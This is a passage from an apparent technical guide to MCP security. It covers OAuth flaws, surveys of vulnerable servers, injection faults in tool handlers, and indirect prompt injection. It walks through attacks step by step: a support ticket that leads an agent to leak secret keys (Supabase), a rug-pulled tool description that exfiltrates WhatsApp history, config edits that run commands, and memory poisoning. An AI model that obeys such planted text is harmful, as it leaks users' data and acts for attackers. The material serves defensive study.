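MCP doesn't require any of this between the server and the backend. Its authorization rules cover the connection between the client and the MCP server. Under those rules, the server "may" act as an OAuth client to other services, and RFC 8693 isn't among the listed underlying standards. Many backends accept only a key. Others could accept a token but can't apply the name in it, because the database has a single account for the whole application and no rules for individual employees. Scheduled jobs have no employee to log in. So a server can use OAuth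 correctly with its clients and still send one static key to the backend.

The shop can make that arrangement safer by having the MCP server apply the Belgian rule before it returns a record and log the employee's identity with each call. The server must take the identity from the verified token, because trusting a header or argument that the caller fills in would repeat the ServiceNow mistake. Enforcement then depends entirely on the MCP server, as it would have depended on Tymshare's compiler if the compiler had checked file names. If a developer adds a fifth tool and forgets the check, that tool can reach all 50,000 records.

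### How MCP's rules developed

MCP acquired these rules over about 20 months.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules; clients and servers could agree on their own method |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for all clients |
| June 2025 | Clients must name a token's audience and servers must check it; no token passthrough |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents recommended; dynamic registration reduced to an option |
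| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer when the response names it; dynamic registration deprecated; state handles replace sessions |

The March 2025 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) makes authorization optional and says that HTTP implementations "should" follow its authorization rules, although Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for HTTP connections from that date. The July 2026 revision has the same wording. A server that lets anyone call its tools can therefore conform to the protocol.

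In the March 2025 revision, the MCP server could issue its own tokens as well as check them, and the rules contained no explicit audience check. The June revision treated the server as an OAuth resource server, which only checks tokens, while a separate authorization server logs users in and issues tokens (Parecki, 2025). *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the June change log, explains that clients had to start naming the intended audience so that malicious servers couldn't obtain tokens meant for others.

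The November 2025 change affected how authorization servers recognize clients. Under dynamic registration, any program can send the authorization server a name and a return address and receive a client ID. This suits MCP, where a client may connect to a server its developer has never heard of, but it also lets a stranger register under a familiar name. With a client ID metadata document, the client ID is the web address of that document. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that it lists the return address in the request, which an impostor can't add to a document on somebody else's website.

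The impostor can still publish a document on his own website, so users and administrators have to pay attention to the domain. Desktop clients are also vulnerable because they usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address on the user's own machine where any local program can listen. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, metadata documents alone can't prevent this kind of impersonation. The guidance requires the consent page to show the host name of the return address and recommends an extra warning for `localhost`.

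The issuer check in the July 2026 revision addresses mix-up attacks. An assistant may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the client send him a code that an honest server issued. The client must now compare the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded in step 2 before it sends the code anywhere. Authorization servers "should" include the issuer but don't have to. If a server's metadata doesn't advertise the feature and its response omits the issuer, the client proceeds without the check.

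Tabata points out that none of the July changes introduces a new concept, because OAuth deployments have handled the same problems for years. That is somewhat reassuring for a company with an experienced identity team, but developers who first encounter OAuth through MCP still have just as much to learn.

The July release also lists Enterprise Managed Authorization among the protocol's official extensions. It lets a company use its own login system to control which MCP servers each employee may use, so employees don't have to judge a consent page for every server. A server reached this way can still use a shared key for its backend.

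Deployed software lags behind the MCP specification. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November one. Dynamic registration will also remain for some time, since MCP keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months. A company that relies on a protection should check that its clients, MCP servers and authorization servers implement it.

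### When a proxy reuses consent

Dynamic registration can also combine with an ordinary browser cookie to create another confused deputy. Suppose the shop's staff keep documents with an outside service and reach them through an MCP server that acts as a proxy. The proxy has a single client ID at the document service, whichever MCP client is calling. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes how an attacker could exploit this:

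1. An employee connects the assistant through the proxy and approves the access. The document service stores a cookie in her browser, recording that she has consented to the proxy.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and gives his own server as the return address.
3. He sends the employee a link that starts an authorization request for his client, and she clicks it.
4. Her browser sends the cookie to the document service. The request carries the proxy's usual client ID, so the service skips the consent page.
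5. The document service gives the proxy a code. The proxy creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and reads the employee's documents through the proxy.

PKCE doesn't stop this attack. It protects a code from someone who intercepts another client's request, but here the attacker's own client made the request and has the verifier. The employee consented to the proxy, and the document service can't distinguish between the clients behind the proxy.

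The proxy does have that information, so it must show its own consent page before it forwards anyone to the document service. The page must show the client's name, the permissions and the return address, and the proxy must store the answer separately for each user and client. It must also reject any return address that doesn't exactly match the registered one. The proxy uses a random value called `state` to connect the response to the original request, and it must not set the cookie that holds this value until the employee has approved. Otherwise, an attacker can construct a link that bypasses the consent page.

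### State handles are not credentials

A stateless server gives the model identifiers called state handles in place of a session. Suppose `search_tickets` finds 300 tickets and returns the first 20, along with a handle, `results-318`, for fetching the rest. If the server returns results to anyone who presents their handle, a Belgian employee can try `results-319` and read a colleague's search results from France.

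MCP's rule against accepting a handle as proof of permission is meant to stop one user from using a handle to reach another user's stored state. Long random handles are hard to guess, and expiry dates limit how long one can be misused, but neither is enough because the model has to read the handle to pass it on, which leaves it in the conversation and any log of it. The MCP guidance therefore recommends storing the state under both the user and the handle, such as `employee-311:results-318`, with the user taken from the verified token. The server then rejects the handle if anyone else presents it.

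The server can't do this while the shop's tokens identify only the assistant, because every employee would have the same first half of that combination. It would need tokens that identify individual employees.

### What Zhou and colleagues found on live servers

A May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues measures how far deployed servers meet these requirements. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each an MCP greeting, and 7,973 answered as MCP servers should. The researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found one that wasn't a real MCP server, so the count looks reliable.

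Of the servers, 40.55% were open to anyone. Among the rest, 2,428 (about 51%) used OAuth and 2,312 used static tokens or keys.

The researchers then tested how well servers had implemented OAuth, but only on a small part of the 2,428:

| Selection step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Servers using OAuth | 2,428 |
| Offered dynamic client registration | 1,118 |
| Minus 387 duplicates and 32 that needed no authentication | 699 |
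| Minus 573 that the researchers couldn't test | 126 |
| Minus 7 that returned a response without any user action | 119 |

Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 were behind strict company access controls, 207 had connection or other failures, and 50 turned out not to support dynamic registration.

The researchers connected to the 119 servers with a coding assistant, recorded the traffic, and sent altered requests to see which ones the servers would accept. Their tool raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw:

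| Flaw | Servers |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Server accepts requests with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 |
| Consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| Server doesn't strictly check the return address against the registered one | 28 |
| Server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 |
| PKCE protects the MCP login but not the login to the outside service | 12 |
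| An attacker can alter a return address stored inside `state` | 7 |
| A one-time code works more than once | 6 |
| `state` is missing or predictable | 3 |

Zhou and colleagues don't explain why these rows add up to 335, ten more than the total they give. The difference is too small to affect the overall pattern.

The most common flaw works like the proxy attack but needs no cookie. An attacker registers a client with his own return address and sends the victim a link. The victim sees the genuine login page and approves, and the authorization server sends the code to the attacker. Other flaws become serious when combined. One server, which let AI tools edit a company's documents and projects, accepted both an altered return address and requests without PKCE. An attacker could have redirected a code to himself and exchanged it without a verifier. The disclosures led to nine entries in the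 public register of vulnerabilities, seven of them for unrestricted registration.

However, the researchers kept only servers with dynamic registration, because they couldn't automate the tests otherwise, so the 119 servers aren't a sample of all OAuth servers. The most common flaw is in dynamic registration itself, so the 1,310 OAuth servers that don't advertise this feature can't have that flaw in the same form. The selection also excluded the 316 servers behind strict company controls, which are probably better protected than average. The study therefore shows flaws in 119 of 2,428 OAuth servers, or 4.9%, and doesn't give a rate for the rest.

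The study does support a strong conclusion about publicly reachable servers where strangers can register. Of these 119 servers, 102 (85.7%) also had weak PKCE or an inadequate consent page, although MCP had required PKCE for more than a year by then. Still, the headline result is less unusual than it sounds. In an earlier test cited by Zhou and colleagues, 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

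The shares also differ greatly from Astrix's counts of source code, in which static keys far outnumbered OAuth. Many of those repositories contain programs that people run on their own machines, where MCP's OAuth flow isn't meant to apply. Astrix also looked mostly at the second hop, while Zhou and colleagues looked at the first. A server that uses OAuth with its clients and a static key with its backend would correctly count as OAuth in Zhou and colleagues' study and as a static key in Astrix's.

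### What a valid token leaves open

Suppose the shop now does everything correctly. Employee 311 has logged in and consented, her token's audience is the MCP server, and the server exchanges that token for one that the backend accepts. The backend refuses her request for a customer in France.

She then asks the assistant to summarize a ticket from a Belgian customer. The ticket contains an instruction, made to look as if it came from the shop, to look up every other Belgian customer. If the model follows it, each call passes every token check, because the token is valid and the employee may read those records, and the backend returns all 4,000. The assistant is then a confused deputy, using the employee's authority on behalf of the person who wrote the ticket. Delegation has only reduced the exposure from 50,000 records to 4,000.

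OAuth shows that an employee gave an application access to a service. It can't show that she wanted a particular call, because she consented before the model chose it. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a post by the vendor Permit.io, argues that each action therefore needs a policy check beyond OAuth scopes. Permit.io sells such checks, but its argument depends only on consent coming before the model's choice.

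The shop could add a rule that `get_customer` works only for the customer whose ticket the employee has open. Her ticketing program would have to identify that customer to the server, because the model's account of the task may already reflect the planted text. The rule would block the other 3,999 lookups. It would still allow an unwanted lookup of the open ticket's customer, because the request would be identical to one the employee wanted.

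## Weaknesses in the interfaces that agents call

Tokens and policy rules determine whether a call is allowed. The tool's handler, the server function that carries out the call, then turns the model's arguments into a database query, a file path or a web request. A mistake in that step can give the caller far more access than intended, and the permission checks won't catch it because the call itself was allowed.

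Most of these mistakes are much older than MCP, and any HTTP interface can contain them. Agents make them easier to reach because an MCP server lists its tools and their arguments on request, while an attacker usually has to discover or guess how a web application's internal interface works.

An agent's model writes the arguments for a tool call, whereas in an ordinary application the developer's code builds the request, perhaps from a form with a few fixed choices. Text planted in a customer's message can therefore influence the arguments. A developer who thinks of the assistant as a trusted internal program may leave out the checks that a public form would have.

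Agents also tend to get broader tools, such as "run this SQL query" or "fetch this address". These are convenient because the model can write the request itself, so one tool can answer questions that nobody planned for. But the handler can't easily distinguish a harmful request from a useful one.

### Faults in tool handlers

SQL is the language in which many databases take their queries. SQL injection becomes possible when a program builds a query by joining pieces of text. Suppose the backend answers `search_tickets` with the first of these lines:

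```python
db.execute("SELECT id, subject FROM tickets WHERE subject LIKE '%" + words + "%'")
db.execute("SELECT id, subject FROM tickets WHERE subject LIKE ?", ["%" + words + "%"])
```

A search for O'Brien breaks the first line, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text and the database reads the rest as SQL. An attacker can choose that text so that the query returns data from other tables. The second line sends the search words separately from the SQL, so the database never reads them as SQL. This method, called a parameterized query, works for values but not for the names of tables or databases. If a tool takes such a name as an argument, the handler must check it against a list of permitted names.

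In server-side request forgery (SSRF), a caller gets a server to contact an address the caller can't reach directly. If `fetch_page` runs inside the shop's network, it may be able to open internal administration pages. On many cloud machines it could also reach the internal metadata service, which gives programs temporary credentials. Padilla reported an SSRF fault in epwforge, a document-processing server whose `fetch_url` tool accepted any address. The fix was a list of approved domains.

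The shop could use such a list, since its staff need only a few couriers' websites. A tool that must open arbitrary pages is harder to secure. Its handler should look up the numeric address behind the domain name, reject it if it is private or internal, connect only to the address it checked, and repeat these steps for every redirect.

In a path traversal attack, a caller puts directory steps, such as `..` for the parent directory, in a file name to get outside the folder that a tool should stay in. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in lanhu-mcp, a server that manages project messages. One of its tools takes a web address, extracts a project number from it and puts the number into a file path. The handler doesn't check that the value is a number, so a caller can supply directory steps instead and read other files. To prevent this, a handler should resolve all directory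 steps and links in the path, then confirm that the result is still inside the permitted folder.

The same fault can occur in a web request. The shop's MCP server checks the format of a customer number before building the address `/customers/20417`. Without that check, a "number" containing slashes and dots could turn the lookup into a request for another part of the backend, and the server would attach the shared key to that request.

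Command injection can give an attacker control of the machine. Sun and colleagues found this weakness in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop. Its file-writing tool inserted the requested path into a shell command with administrator rights. Punctuation in the path could end that command and start another, giving the attacker control of the container in which bytebot runs.

A handler can avoid the shell by starting a program directly and passing its arguments as a separate list. Sun and colleagues consider this the strongest kind of remedy because it removes the place where injection happens, whereas a list of permitted values protects only if it's complete. The handler must still ensure that the program won't interpret an argument as one of its options.

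Zhou and colleagues found that about four in ten public servers lack authentication. This makes all these faults worse, because a stranger can send harmful arguments straight to the server without influencing a model. A developer can require a credential and, if a server is meant for one machine, set it to accept connections only from that machine.

### Database servers with incomplete checks

Akamai, which sells network and security services, used an AI-assisted automated tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers. It published findings on three, all of which connect agents to databases.

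The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analyzing large amounts of data, verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and checked queries before running them. However, its `exec_query` function also took a database name, which the server did not check. The server put this name in front of the query, and its validator examined only the first part of the combined text. Anyone with access to a connected client could therefore run their own SQL (CVE-2025-66335). Akamai contacted Apache in late November 2025, and Apache released a patch on December 30.

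The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, had no authentication when it ran over HTTP, and it accepted connections from any network the machine was on. It checked only that queries began with `SELECT`, the SQL keyword for reading data, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table.

This flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10. Akamai says it can allow a full takeover of the database, though the attack it describes only reads data. StarTree, the company behind the server, added OAuth as an option two weeks after Akamai contacted it. The weak query check remained, so the change helps only operators who turn on OAuth.

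The third server belongs to Alibaba's RDS database service. One component searches stored descriptions of database tables and returns results to anyone who can reach it (CVE-2026-9680). A stranger could learn the tables' names and structure, but not the records in them, and this would help in planning an attack. Alibaba decided not to fix the flaw.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. It doesn't say how many of the other servers had faults, so its review can't establish how common such faults are. The Doris and Pinot cases are more useful as a warning about validators. Both projects had code to detect harmful queries, but it checked too little of what the database would execute.

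### How common the faults are

Padilla's July 2026 study comes closer to a measurement. He ran an automated scanner with 34 test modules against 414 of the 640 live servers he had confirmed. The scanner examined the servers' listings and sent test values to their tools. He checked the strongest results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities, so at most 16% of the tested servers had one that passed his manual check.

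Some of his evidence is indirect. When he gave epwforge the address of the cloud metadata service, the response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. He concluded that the server could reach cloud credentials, although for ethical reasons he retrieved no content. A metadata service normally responds within milliseconds, so the delay could also mean the connection failed. The tool did lack an address check, but the delay doesn't prove that an attacker could have obtained credentials.

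Padilla did the manual checks alone, and 49 of his 68 reports were still confidential when he published. Other researchers could examine only 19.

He found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. At one point he calls these servers unauthenticated, but many of them used static tokens or keys. He counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464 (22.8%). He couldn't test servers that rejected his first probes, and those servers are probably better protected. In Zhou and colleagues' larger survey, about 70% of servers didn't use OAuth.

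Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without authentication. He identified them mainly from their names, descriptions and arguments, so the count reflects what servers advertise. He didn't establish how much damage each tool could do.

VIPER-MCP, a program by Sun and colleagues, starts from source code to look for SSRF, path traversal and command injection. It first traces each tool argument through the code to see whether the argument can reach a dangerous function, such as one that opens a file, without passing an adequate check. It also identifies the tool through which an agent would supply that argument.

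A language model then writes requests intended to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value. VIPER-MCP gives each request to a working agent connected to the server and records whether the value reaches the dangerous function. It gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for the choice of tool and one for how far the value got. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the next attempt rephrases the task. If the tool was right but the value didn't reach the function, the next attempt changes only the value.

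VIPER-MCP needs repeated attempts because agents often alter what they pass on. With lanhu-mcp, the agent at first replaced the harmful value with an ordinary project number. With context-sync, a server that runs commands for the version-control program Git, the agent neutralized the quotation marks that the attack needed. VIPER-MCP succeeded after five rounds against lanhu-mcp and eight against context-sync, so these changes stop crude attacks but not persistent ones.

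Changing the agent's model made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused to write attacks, but when GPT-5.4-mini wrote them, an agent running on Haiku triggered faults in 83 of 130 vulnerable servers, compared with 84 to 88 for agents running on the four other models.

VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities across 39,884 public repositories and triggered each one in a test, with a visible effect. When the paper was written, 67 had received CVE numbers. The true number of vulnerabilities is probably higher, because the program doesn't look for SQL injection or missing authentication and can attack only servers it can start in isolation. It also deliberately ignores tools meant to run arbitrary commands, so a server that offers a shell to every caller could pass.

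Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable and 130 non-vulnerable servers. VIPER-MCP missed 10 of the vulnerable servers (7.7%) and raised no false alarms, while the other scanners missed 63.8% and 73.1%. But 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had found their vulnerabilities. If it found all of those again, its 10 misses were among the remaining 63, a miss rate of about 16%, which is still good but about twice the published rate.

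In these tests, the attack reached the agent as a request from its own user. Instructions hidden in a customer's ticket would first have to divert the model from the employee's task, so the results don't show how often that kind of attack would succeed.

### Who controls the command that starts a server

When a host uses a local server over stdio, MCP's official software development kits (SDKs) start the server by running a command from a configuration, such as `python` followed by the name of a script. In April 2026, researchers and MCP's developers disagreed about whether this behavior was a vulnerability.

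According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, MCP has a critical flaw at its core because its SDKs run any command they receive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* explains that the command runs even if it doesn't start a working MCP server. The host gets an error message, but by then the command may already have deleted files or copied keys.

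Anthropic told OX Security that this was expected behavior. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the company said it wasn't a valid vulnerability because changing the configuration file "requires explicit user permission". A security page published under the Model Context Protocol name similarly states that a malicious stdio server can already execute code because somebody has chosen to run it, and that the SDK's stdio transport isn't a sandbox.

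This position is reasonable when the computer's owner writes the configuration, since the owner could run the same command directly. The SDK code that Cantina quotes also starts the program without a shell, so punctuation in an argument can't start a second command.

The argument fails when the person who writes the configuration doesn't own the machine. OX Security found web platforms that let users connect their own MCP servers and, by doing so, choose which commands ran on the company's computers. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections on its website. The researchers changed a request to specify stdio instead, and Letta's production servers ran their command. LangFlow, another tool for building agents, gave a session token to anyone who asked, and OX Security found 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet.

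A configuration can also change without its owner's knowledge. In an attack on the code editor Windsurf, a web page led the editor's agent to add a command to its MCP configuration file, and the command ran without approval. OX Security says that, of the editors it tested, only Windsurf allowed this without any action from the user. Cursor's developers replied that a user must accept such an edit, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's security product. Anthropic's point about permission applies more to Cursor than to Windsurf.

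OX Security suggested that the SDK run only commands that developers had permitted in advance, unless they set a flag called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. Having to set the flag would warn developers who didn't realize they were passing a stranger's input to the operating system.

A list that contains only program names would protect less. Flowise, also used for building agents, already had such a list and removed special characters from the input. OX Security got past both checks by using a permitted program's option for running other commands. OX Security presents this as evidence that developers can't solve the problem on their own, but the same trick would defeat a list of program names inside the SDK. The list would have to specify the permitted arguments as well.

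The scale of the problem is also uncertain. OX Security cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The flyingpenguin post attributes 73 million downloads to the Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so a single installation can count twice. More importantly, a download creates this risk only if somebody untrusted can set the command. The successful tests on six live platforms are better evidence that some developers had allowed this.

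An application that lets users add servers should accept only remote connections, or let users choose from complete commands that its developers wrote. The shop's assistant connects over HTTP to one server that its developers chose, so this problem doesn't affect it.

### Does each added server increase the risk?

VentureBeat reported that a system with ten MCP servers has a 92% probability of being exploited. The figure comes from Pynt (2025), an API security vendor that examined 281 popular MCP setups. Pynt checked whether each one exposed a sensitive capability, such as writing files or calling a cloud service, and whether it took input from an untrusted source, such as email or web pages. It rated setups with both traits as high risk.

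Pynt found a sensitive capability in 72% of the setups, untrusted input in 13%, and both in 9%. It then estimated the risk of combining servers, where one might supply the untrusted input and another the sensitive capability. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Pynt didn't disclose how it calculated these estimates.

The three percentages are enough for a simple check. If someone picks `n` servers independently and at random, the chance that the group has both traits is:

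```text
P(n) = 1 - 0.87^n - 0.28^n + 0.24^n
```

Here 0.87 is the share of servers without untrusted input and 0.28 is the share without a sensitive capability. The 24% with neither trait are in both groups, so the last term corrects for subtracting them twice.

| Connected servers | Pynt's estimate | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | More than 70% | 50% |
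| 10 | 92% | 75% |

Pynt's estimates are too high for random selection. They might still be right for the combinations people use, since someone who connects an email server may be especially likely to connect a tool that acts on the messages. But Pynt would have to show which combinations it counted.

Even a correct figure would give only the share of systems in which untrusted text and a sensitive capability occur together, not the probability of an attack. An attacker would still have to get text into the system and get the model to act on it, and an approval step or a narrow credential could stop the action. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* describes a working example in which text from a web-scraping tool ended up as a command in a shell tool. The example shows that two servers can be dangerous together, but not how often this happens.

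The number of servers is a poor guide to this danger. Ten servers that handle only trusted internal data would pose no risk by Pynt's definition. The shop's single MCP server already counts as high risk because `search_tickets` returns strangers' messages and `update_article` changes public pages. Before connecting another server, the shop should ask what untrusted text that server would bring in and what new actions it would allow.

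### A raw query tool or `get_customer`

Suppose the shop's developers consider replacing `get_customer` with `run_sql`, a tool that accepts any query. They would no longer have to write a new tool for every kind of question.

| | `run_sql(query)` | `get_customer(customer_id)` |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one call can return | All 50,000 customer records | One customer's record |
| What a call can change | Anything the key permits, unless the database account is read-only | Nothing |
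| What the server can check | Whether the SQL looks acceptable | Whether the number is valid and the employee may see that customer |
| Questions it can answer | Almost any question about the data | Questions about one known customer |

If a planted instruction causes the model to collect customer data, `run_sql` can return everything in one call, while `get_customer` would take 50,000 calls. At a limit of 30 lookups an hour, those calls would take more than two months, which would give the shop time to notice.

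The developers could instead limit `run_sql` to 100 rows per call. The agent would then need only 500 calls, or about 17 hours at the same rate. SQL can combine many records into one row, so the server would also have to limit the size of each result.

The narrow tool is less useful for questions that involve many customers. If an employee asks how many people in Ghent are waiting for a refund, the agent would have to call `get_customer` for every customer in the city. The developers could add `count_open_refunds(city)`, which runs one fixed query and returns a number. But they would have to write and maintain such a tool for each common question, and every tool description takes up space in the model's context.

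A query tool may be worth the risk for a data analyst who asks something different every day, though it should preferably run on a copy of the data without names and addresses. Support staff mostly ask the same few questions, so the shop should keep `get_customer`. It could also limit the tool to returning only the fields a task needs, since an employee who wants an address doesn't need the customer's past orders.

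The handler still has to be correct. If the backend inserted the customer number directly into the text of its SQL query without checking its format, an attacker could use `get_customer` to run their own queries, and the shared key wouldn't restrict those queries.

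## How tool results influence the agent's next action

A handler that works correctly can still return harmful text. `search_tickets` returns what customers wrote, and one of them may have written instructions for the assistant. If the assistant follows them, it acts for that customer instead of the employee. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model and only has to leave text where the agent will read it.

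### Every result is also an input

In an ordinary program, the answer to a database query goes where the developer's code puts it. In an agent, the answer joins the user's request in the sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads, so it also helps determine what the program does next. The agent's next action can be written like this:

```text
a[t] ~ π( · | s, u, a[1], o[1], ..., a[t-1], o[t-1] )
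```

Here `s` is the system text (the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions), and `u` is the user's request. Each `a` is an action, such as a tool call, and each `o` is the result of an action. The policy `π` assigns a probability to every possible next action, and the model samples one.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines the attacker in similar terms, as someone who can replace some tool results with his own text but can't change the system text, the request, the model or the software that carries out the calls. In the shop, anyone who can send a ticket can write part of what `search_tickets` returns.

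Suppose an employee asks the assistant to look through this morning's complaints about late parcels and update the help article on delivery times. The assistant makes three calls:

1. `search_tickets` returns 20 tickets. One of them asks the assistant to add a "new refund hotline" to the delivery article, with the attacker's phone number.
2. `fetch_page` gets the courier's notice about delays. Nothing is wrong with this call.
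3. `update_article` publishes the new delivery times, and the phone number with them.

The ticket is `o[1]`, so it is an input to both later calls, but it changed only the last one. An employee who checked the call right after the ticket would have seen a normal request to a courier's website. The ticket could also have prompted an extra `get_customer` call. That customer's record would then have been in the context, and the assistant could have copied it into the article.

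Parameterized queries reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands, but a language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence. Special markers in that sequence show where a tool result begins and ends, and the model treats the text between them differently only because it learned to in training.

Developers can't stop tool results from influencing the agent altogether, because an agent that ignored them would be useless. A ticket that reads "I've moved, please send my order to the new address" is a request from an outsider, but the employee using the assistant probably wants it to take the request into account. The model has to judge which requests in a result matter to the user's task, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

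### Other text that a server controls

Tool descriptions reach the model before the first call, so a description can affect a task even if the agent never uses that tool. *MCP-38* points out that the schema for a tool's arguments can also contain descriptions. These are also free text, and the protocol doesn't check their content. A reviewer who reads only the tool's main description could miss an instruction attached to an argument.

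A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration that the security company Invariant Labs published in April 2025. A user had connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a second server that offered a random fact of the day. The second server later added instructions for using the WhatsApp tool to its own tool's description, and the agent used the WhatsApp tool, which the user already trusted, to send the user's message history to the attacker's phone number.

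SmarterArticles concludes that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant, which is true of hosts that ask for approval only once per tool. If a host shows the full arguments of every call, an attentive user could at least notice an unfamiliar number and a very long message.

A host can defend against rug pulls by storing a hash of each tool description when the user approves it and asking again if the hash changes. But most malicious servers may not need to change anything after approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, OX Security examined more than 540,000 open-source components between July and October 2026 and found that 82% of the malicious MCP servers were malicious in the first version it saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with. OX Security also found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where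 the publisher can change a tool's code without changing its description.

OX Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning, meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description, in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged. The figure covers only servers that already looked suspicious, so it doesn't show how common poisoned descriptions are among all servers.

Error messages can also carry an attacker's instructions. MCP recommends passing a tool's errors back to the model so that it can correct its call, so it is reasonable for the model to treat an error as advice. If `fetch_page` opens a hostile site, the site can return a fake error that tells the agent to try again with the customer's email address in the URL. This looks much like a genuine message about a missing field.

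Some agents save notes for later tasks. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that an ordinary injection usually ends with the conversation, but a planted note can affect a different conversation weeks later. If the shop's assistant read a hostile ticket and saved the note "refunds under €200 need no check", deleting the ticket wouldn't delete the note. Kasabji adds that most examples so far come from researchers, not attackers. The shop could avoid the problem by not letting the assistant save notes during tasks where it reads customers' messages.

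### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make an agent give away a database's secrets. The company used a test system on Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers. The database had tables for support tickets and their messages and, according to the software project Tansive, a table called `integration_tokens` that held secret API keys.

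Supabase offers row-level security, a set of database rules that control which rows each user can see. For example, a customer might be able to read only his own tickets. In the demonstration, the agent in the code editor Cursor reached the database through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains that the agent connected as `service_role`, a role to which these rules don't apply.

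The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker opened a support ticket. His message was addressed to the agent and told it to read `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. A developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent ran a query for the tickets, and the attacker's message came back as part of the result.
4. The agent ran a second query, which read the secret keys. The database allowed this because of the role.
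5. The agent inserted the keys into the table of support messages.
6. The attacker opened his ticket and read them.

The attacker had only a customer's access and no stolen credentials. Each query was within the role's permissions. Willison notes that similar attacks usually rely on users combining several MCP servers, while here a single server supplied the hostile message, the private data and a way to send that data back.

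Supabase replied in September 2025. In Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the company accepted that connecting an agent to a live production database without further safeguards can leak data. It also objected to how others had presented the case:

- No customer had reported a leak through MCP.
- MCP didn't "bypass" row-level security, which remained in force. The server in the demonstration had simply run with higher privileges.
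- Supabase had never hosted an MCP server. It published the code, and developers or other companies ran it.
- The problem comes from how language models use tools and isn't specific to MCP.

The objection about row-level security is correct, because the database followed its rules, which let `service_role` read everything. The developer needed to use a different role rather than patch the database. The harm is still the same for the person whose keys ended up in a ticket. The lack of reported leaks is weak evidence that none have happened, because a leak of this kind consists of permitted queries and may go unnoticed.

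Supabase wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and tested the warning on less capable models to make sure they obeyed it. It also tried using language models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and the company concluded that developers should never connect an agent directly to production data.

It also advised developers to keep approving each call by hand, but warned that people get tired of doing so. Its documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which would have blocked the write into the ticket.

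The shop can't follow the main recommendation because its support staff need real customer records, but the reasoning behind it still applies. The shop's assistant reads strangers' messages while holding a key that gives access to everything, as Cursor did. It can also write to public help pages, which an attacker can read without opening a ticket.

### Defenses that act on the model

Supabase's warning is an example of marking untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests two such methods. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result so that the model doesn't lose track of it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents with tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept adjusting the attack to the defense succeeded more than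 95% of the time against both. People attacking by hand also succeeded, 265 times against spotlighting and 178 times against sandwiching.

The 95% figure is out of date because the models have changed since 2025. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has persisted, however. It explains why Supabase's tests could go well while the risk remained, since testing with known attacks shows only that those attacks fail.

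Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. They show it conflicts between the system text, the user and a tool result, and reward it for following the source with more authority. OpenAI has automated much of this work. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that improves by self-play, training against a defending model that learns at the same time. OpenAI used the attacking model to harden GPT-5.6, which it calls "highly robust" to prompt injection.

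Classifiers work outside the main model. Some inspect each tool result before the agent acts on it, and others inspect the agent's proposed calls. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that cleaned tool results and stopped nearly all attacks until the researchers gave an attacking model ten rounds to revise its text against that filter.

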